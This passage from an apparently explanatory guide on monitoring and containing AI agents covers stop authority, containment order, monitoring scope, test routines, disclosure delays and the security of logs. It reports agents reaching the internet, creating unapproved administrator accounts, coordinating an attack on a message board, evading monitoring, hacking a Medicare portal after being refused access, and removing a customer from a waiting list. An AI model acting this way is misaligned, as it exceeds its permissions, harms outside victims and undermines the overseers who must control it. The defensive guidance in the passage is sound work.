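The September case is better evidence because the monitors were not given the answer in advance. They flagged the model's route to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. However, OpenAI chose and reported this case itself, and one success cannot show how many similar events the monitors missed.

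### Who may stop a run

People who received and understood the port-sweep alert of 27 June still let the run continue, so a company has to decide in advance who may stop which activities. OpenAI's plan lets the people who receive its most severe alerts end an experiment. OpenAI also promises to name who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and restore service.

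A similar division for the invented company might look like this:

| Who decides | What they may stop without asking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One run's tokens and network access | A run tries a decoy password |
| On-call responder | Any run, or all runs of one kind | Several coding runs read the same suspicious file |
| Head of security | A shared service | The package cache, which would halt all 300 daily runs |
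| A named executive | Restarting after a serious incident | Coding runs resume with new permissions |

The agent's owner should be able to stop it but not overrule a pause, because the owner wants the work finished. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, suggests in Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for its results, and the head of security for what the agent can access and how quickly the company can stop it.

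OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second rule changes the response to uncertain alerts. Under it, OpenAI would have expected the on-call staff to pause the run on 27 June, because they could not have shown that the port-sweep alert was false.

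This rule disrupts more work when there are more false alarms. Suppose reviewers at the invented company can clear 90% of false alerts within half an hour. With one rule and 1,095 false alerts a year, they would pause about 110 harmless runs a year, or two a week. With two independent rules, they would pause about one a year. Most pauses would delay a code change by about an hour, which does little harm compared with a breach. Pausing the package cache would be far more disruptive, so it should require stronger evidence.

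Half an hour is still slow for some attacks. If checks run every 30 minutes, and notification and the decision each take another 30, an agent could work for 90 minutes before anyone pauses it. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of gaining administrator access. According to OpenAI, during the July attack one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, and another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. People cannot respond that quickly, so software should act first on alerts that are almost never false, such as those triggered by the use of a decoy or the creation of an unapproved administrator account.

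OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically when staff did not respond to a page. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two later internal cases that fell below the severity level for paging the security team, and neither run stopped automatically. A company that copies OpenAI's rules should set its severity levels as carefully as its response times, because a 30-minute limit has no effect on an alert that never reaches the on-call staff.

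The vendor's monitoring may not stop a run either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that automatic stopping depends on how a customer's program sends its requests. For some requests, OpenAI can send an alert but does not stop the conversation, and the system does not cover one older type of request. Customers also have to subscribe to project alerts, and somebody has to connect them to the on-call rota.

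This kind of monitoring works after the fact, so an action may be complete before anyone detects it. A check before the action avoids that delay. OpenAI's programming agent has a mode in which a second model reviews any command that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. Based on early experiments, OpenAI reports that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. Checking every command would slow ordinary work, but the invented company could require a check for the few that create accounts, change permissions or contact a new outside address.

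The team should rehearse the whole process every few months. A tester can start a harmless run that uses a decoy, then record when the alert fires, when somebody answers and when the run stops. OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping runs after its alert of 19 July. A rehearsal takes little effort and can reveal a delay like that.

### The order of containment

Stopping a run carelessly can destroy the evidence of what it did. For most incidents, responders should work in this order:

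1. **Preserve evidence.** Freeze the container so that nothing in it can act, then copy its memory and disk. Save the relevant logs and the contents of any shared place it used.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel the run's tokens, close its open sessions, and replace any secret it could have read.
3. **Isolate.** Cut the network connections of the container, its host machine and any service it may have taken over.
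4. **Clean shared places.** Remove messages, altered packages, accounts and saved memories, then search for other copies.

Collecting evidence comes first because containers are temporary. OpenAI's event table records that containers and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs. Cleanup is left until last because it destroys evidence and a run that is still active can put back what was removed.

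The order is not fixed. If an agent is copying customer data out of the company, responders should cut the connection at once, even if this loses some of the container's memory. On 5 July, OpenAI took its cache offline and preserved the storage before cleaning anything, which is reasonable when the compromised system is a shared service and any run that uses it could have caused the compromise.

Responders usually need to stop more than the first suspicious run. At the invented company, coding runs read summaries about 600 times a day and report runs write 80, so each summary is read seven or eight times on average. If a summary contains a malicious instruction, the team should pause every run that read it and check what those runs wrote. The team also needs to disable automatic retries. OpenAI warns customers not to retry a stopped task automatically, since a scheduler that treats the stop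 as an ordinary failure may start the same work again. Stopping a run does not undo its changes, so somebody has to review them.

In a clean-up in the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 areas of the cache that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. One of those accounts had existed for about eight hours. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running, because ending the current runs would not have prevented anyone from starting new ones.

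By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the same family of models was shut down. Six days later they found another, low-traffic version of the model still running. Responders should therefore search the logs for activity from the supposedly stopped agents every day for at least a week.

Before anyone approves a restart, the team should explain how the run gained access, show that the same route no longer works, and confirm that the alert that should have caught it now fires. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July with one route closed, and agents reached the internet again within a day.

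## Setting the scope of monitoring, and what it leaves unseen

Logs, alerts and rehearsals take staff time, so a security team cannot give every system the same attention. It has to choose which shared resources to monitor closely, which to check occasionally and which only to list. It also needs to know what each choice will cause it to miss.

### What official guidance recommends

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. They tell organisations to monitor "all agent operations, including internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs". This includes users' prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions. They also want several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against the logs. Because they advise using agents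 only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a company that follows all of their advice should have less to monitor.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote a report on managing agents to accompany the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities. They begin with least privilege, which they define as giving an agent only the capabilities its current task needs and adjusting them as the task changes. They say any extra access should require explicit authorisation. In their division of the work, the agent's developer builds checks that run before each tool call, the company using the agent decides which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud provider supplies isolated places to run it.

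| Subject | Six cyber agencies | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The minimum for the task, with temporary credentials for powerful actions | The minimum for the current task, changing as the task does |
| Records | All operations, in a storage-efficient form | Inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, in logs that reveal tampering |
| Human approval | Before actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse | At set points, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable |
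| Retired agents | Regular comparison of the list with live agents | Left to future research |

Neither document is law, and neither sets a target for how quickly an alert should fire or how many actions may go untraced. Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as a baseline on which many governments agree, but call their own findings exploratory. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed live monitoring, alerts, logs and a way to halt agents as measures that organisations may include, so each organisation decides the scope of its monitoring.

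### Why nobody can monitor everything

The invented company's runs make 600,000 tool calls a day. At ten seconds per call, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours, or an eight-hour day for more than 200 people. The six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the agents' logs are large, repetitive and hard to interpret.

Software can read faster than people, but it can examine only what the company can record. The agencies note that tools may operate outside the monitored system. If a coding agent sends a question to a search service on another company's servers, the log will contain the question and the answer but no record of the other systems the service contacted.

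Recording an action takes far less effort than reviewing it, so the team should record widely and reserve live alerts for the resources that matter most. The team can later use old records to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. In August 2026, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website two months earlier. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company found the breach by reviewing records of billions of past evaluation and training runs.

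| What the team leaves out | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Live alerts | Speed: a weekly review finds an event three and a half days later on average |
| Regular review | Discovery: the records help only after something else raises a suspicion |
| Records | Reconstruction: the team cannot work out what happened even after a warning |

A weekly review would have helped explain the attack on Hugging Face but would probably have come too late to stop it.

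### Ranking the shared resources

The six agencies recommend classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A team can rank shared resources similarly by scoring each from 1 to 3 on four questions.

| Question | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many runs share it? | Fewer than 30 a day | 30 to 149 a day | 150 or more a day |
| Can they write to it? | No | Only names or labels | Yes, or they can read secrets in it |
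| What does it hold or lead to? | Nothing else of value | Other runs or systems | Credentials or the customer database, without another agent's decision |
| Can the company undo harm? | Yes, from a copy | Partly | No |

The limits of 30 and 150 are 10% and 50% of the invented company's 300 daily runs. A run shares a resource if it uses the resource directly or through an automatic system, such as the build system that coding runs use. When most runs share complex software, the team should give it three points for write access even if it is listed as read-only in the settings, because OpenAI's cache was not read-only in practice.

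The team then multiplies the four scores. A resource with 27 points or more, the equivalent of three top scores and one bottom score, gets full records and live alerts. One with 9 to 26 points gets records with periodic review, and anything lower needs only an entry in the inventory.

The table shows the result of applying the rule to the company as it is now and after the company withdraws the build system's permission to read the secrets manager. The factors are in the same order as the questions.

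| Resource | Score now | Level now | Score after the change | Level after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 | Live alerts | 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 | Periodic review |
| Secrets manager | 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 | Live alerts | 1 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 | Inventory only |
| Build system | 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 | Live alerts | 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 | Live alerts |
| Package cache | 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 | Live alerts | 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 | Live alerts |
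| Code host | 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 | Live alerts | 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 18 | Periodic review |
| Storage bucket | 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 18 | Periodic review | 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 18 | Periodic review |
| Ticket desk | 1 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | Periodic review | 1 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | Periodic review |

The ticket desk gets three points for the last question because nobody can take back a reply that a customer has read. The bucket gets one point, assuming the company keeps earlier versions of its files. Without them, the bucket would get two points, bringing its total to 36, and would need live alerts. Turning on version history is easier than answering those alerts.

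Withdrawing one permission reduces the number of resources with live alerts from five to two. If each resource needs four measurements and each measurement produces two false alerts a week, false alerts fall from 40 to 16 a week.

The "inventory only" level applies just to the monitoring of agents, so the company should still keep the secrets manager's ordinary security logs. The level is safe only while no agent run can reach the secrets manager, and the company has to confirm this with the nightly reach calculation.

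The scores are judgments, and a resource that scores 54 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 27. Two people should score each resource separately and discuss any answers they disagree on.

### Measures of adequacy

A team can judge its monitoring by four measures. The targets below are for the invented company. Each is based on an event or a calculation that another company could replace with its own.

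| Measure | Target | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents listed | 95% of the estimated total | Compare independent sources |
| Actions traceable to a run | 99.9% | Trace a random sample |
| Time to detect a planted test | 15 minutes with live alerts; one week with periodic review | Time from the test action to the alert or finding |
| Time to revoke a credential | 5 minutes at every resource | Time from revocation to the last accepted request |

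The company has listed 70 of an estimated 75 agents, or 93%, so it needs to list two more to pass 95%. A higher target would mean little because the total is only an estimate. Unlisted agents may contribute to incidents. TechInformed reports that 65% of enterprises in the Cloud Security Alliance's vendor-sponsored survey had an agent-related incident within a year.

At 600,000 tool calls a day, tracing 99.9% of them would still leave 600 untraceable. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, the team needs a random sample of about 3/f calls with no tracing failures. For a rate of 0.1%, that is 3,000 calls, or 0.5% of one day's total. Software can trace this many automatically. If any can't be traced, the team should check whether they involve the same resource, because one untraceable resource is a bigger problem than scattered errors.

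The targets for detection and revocation total 20 minutes, slightly less than the 22 minutes that OpenAI's agents needed in June to create new administrator accounts. The detection target is achievable, since OpenAI's monitors flagged a later incident within 15 minutes. Revocation has to be automatic because the total leaves no time for a meeting. Even if both targets are met, a faster agent could still create accounts before its access is revoked.

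### A quarterly test

The six agencies recommend regular penetration tests and exercises in which staff play the attacker, aimed specifically at agents' behaviour. The invented company could run a test of its own every quarter:

1. A tester from outside the monitoring team chooses ten harmless actions and tells only one executive.
2. The tester compares the inventory with the consoles, authentication logs and app connections, and estimates how many agents are missing.
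3. Software draws 3,000 recent actions at random and tries to trace each to a run.
4. The tester carries out the ten actions over two weeks, including at least one at night and one at a weekend. They might include leaving a message in a folder name, using a decoy password, creating an unapproved account and asking for the deletion of a log.
5. The tester revokes a test token and checks when each resource stops accepting it.
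6. From every environment that should have no internet access, a run tries to contact an outside address that the company owns.
7. The team fixes whatever failed, and the tester repeats those parts within a month.

Even if the monitors catch all ten test actions, the team can be 95% confident only that they would catch at least 74% of similar actions, since 0.74^10 is about 5%. After four perfect quarters, or 40 actions, the figure rises to about 93%. Neither figure applies to methods the tester did not think of.

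With quarterly testing, a fault that appears at a random time will go about 45 days on average before the next test, so the team should also repeat the relevant steps after any major change, such as a new model or a new version of the package cache.

### Breaches that appear only in other people's logs

When an agent attacks an outside service, the company running the agent may have a record of its requests but not of their effects. The service's logs may record the effects without showing that an AI agent was responsible. The breach that OpenAI discovered in August shows how long these two records can go unconnected.

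An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, learned of this from OpenAI. The table gives dates in Australian time and draws on Information Age, except for the last row.

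| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for reporting security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
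| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports the government's disclosure | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the better-known figure of 84 days, which runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that period, but it took 29 days to tell the victim after learning of it. Its review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or credentials.

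The email then waited for almost 36 hours. Services Australia has security analysts on duty at all hours, but its staff checked the inbox for outside reports only once a day. The invented company could avoid the same delay by sending those reports straight to its on-call staff, and the quarterly test should include a message to the address that receives them.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest evaluation took place in April, at least 91 days before the disclosure. If a team bases its monitoring on how it meant to configure an environment, it will miss whatever configuration mistakes allow. The quarterly test therefore tries to get out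 of environments that should be closed.

No rule reliably ensures that a victim learns of an incident quickly. According to The Daily Ittefaq (2026), OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, evaluation or deployment. A company that runs agents should decide in advance who will contact an outside victim, and that person should phone as well as write.

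### Other gaps in the company's own records

Some harmful actions look normal even when the records are complete. In August 2026, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not reverse the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). A monitor that checked only whether the assistant was allowed to use the booking system might have found nothing wrong.

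The six agencies describe a more serious version, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's excessive permissions. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work. To detect it, the company has to check results as well as access, for example by comparing each payment with an order that the agent cannot edit.

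Unknown vulnerabilities create a different gap in monitoring. The agent in the Medicare case did not log in, so a review of accounts and permissions would have found no account to examine. Server records of new files or unexpected programs are more useful here because using them does not require knowing how the intruder got in.

Agents on employees' accounts can also go unnoticed among normal activity. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that employees are often the first to notice when their agent misbehaves. Giving staff a simple way to report this may therefore reveal problems that aren't apparent from the logs.

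The team should put these gaps in a written scope statement and have an executive sign it.

| Gap | What the company can still see | How it might learn of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside services | Its agents' outgoing requests | A report from the victim or a later search of its records |
| Harmful use of valid permissions | A normal-looking action | A check of results or a complaint |
| Unknown vulnerabilities | Changes on the affected server | A host sensor or a supplier's warning |
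| Agents on employees' accounts | The employee's name | A report from the employee |

### Withholding access or monitoring it

Scott argues that preventing access is better than detecting it afterwards. He would ask any vendor to demonstrate whether its product blocks or only reports an authorised agent's request for data that its task does not need. Immuta sells access controls, so he has an interest in the answer, but his point is strong for harm that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a customer database.

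Companies often cannot foresee which access an agent will need. Scott notes that an agent may serve several employees with different permissions, or create another agent for part of its work. Security staff may not know whether a dataset suits a particular task, so he wants the people who own the data to help decide. Noyan's test of task-based permissions showed that software does not yet solve this problem.

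Barriers also fail. TechRadar reports that the agent in the Medicare case was first refused and then got around the restrictions. Australia's acting prime minister said that the agent had "scaled the fence". A company that relied only on barriers would have no way of knowing that an agent had got past them.

The choice depends partly on cost. Let b be the share of runs that need a permission, D the delay when a run has to ask for it, p the share of runs that would misuse it, and H the harm done before monitoring could stop them. On average, withholding the permission is better if

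p × H > b × D

Suppose 5% of runs need the permission, asking takes an hour, and one run in 10,000 would misuse it. Withholding the permission is better if one misuse would do more than 0.05 × 1 / 0.0001 = 500 hours' worth of harm. The theft of a customer database could easily exceed that, whereas restoring a file in the storage bucket might take an hour. The invented company should therefore withhold access to the database and monitor access to the bucket. Because p is a guess, the company should not decide on this calculation alone when the harm is close to the limit.

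The company still has to monitor access that it withholds, but this is easier than monitoring access that it grants. If no run has permission to use the database, any run that appears in the database's log should trigger an alert, so the team does not need a baseline of normal use.

Human approval is a compromise between the two. The six agencies want it before actions such as resetting systems, connecting outside the network and deleting critical records. Bengio and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start approving them without reading. A company should therefore require approval only for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

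### Staff privacy

Monitoring agents also means monitoring the people who use them. Each token at the invented company can include the name of the person who requested the work, so 400 days of records would show when Maria Lopez starts work, which tasks she gives to agents and how often they fail. Her prompts might also mention her health or a dispute with a colleague.

A manager could easily use monitoring records collected for security to judge an employee's performance. Staff who fear this may move their agents to private accounts, where the security team cannot see them. European data protection law also limits monitoring, because it requires employers to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs.

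The invented company can take several precautions:

- Replace names with codes in everyday logs, and keep the list that links them in a separate system.
- Require two people to approve the opening of a full transcript, and record the reason.
- Ban the use of agent logs in performance reviews.
- Tell staff what the company records, who can read it and when it deletes it.
- Let employees see what agents did on their behalf.

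Replacing employees' names with codes protects privacy only partly, because a colleague may recognise an employee from her tasks. Letting employees check a ledger of their agents' actions also helps security, because they may notice an action that no rule would flag. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal for such a ledger.

### The log store as a target

The records that protect the company would also help an attacker. They contain prompts, file names, customers' messages and perhaps a password that an agent printed by mistake. The inventory and the reach graph would show the attacker which systems to try next. Google treats logs as an attack surface that needs its own protection, according to Bengio and colleagues' summary of its approach to securing agents.

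The ranking rule supports the same warning. All 300 daily runs contribute to the log store, and their actions put text into it. The log store may hold credentials, and the company cannot undo a leak. It therefore gets three points on every question and a total score of 81, the same as the customer database today. It needs its own live alerts, especially for large exports and unusual searches by staff.

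Agents can damage logs without intending to hide anything. In an example from the six agencies, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

The company can also reduce what a thief would find. Software can remove recognisable passwords and card numbers before storing a record. The company can encrypt full transcripts with a key that the people who manage the storage do not hold, and delete the transcripts sooner than the short records of who did what. But a 30-day limit on keeping transcripts would have erased those of the Medicare breach before OpenAI found it.
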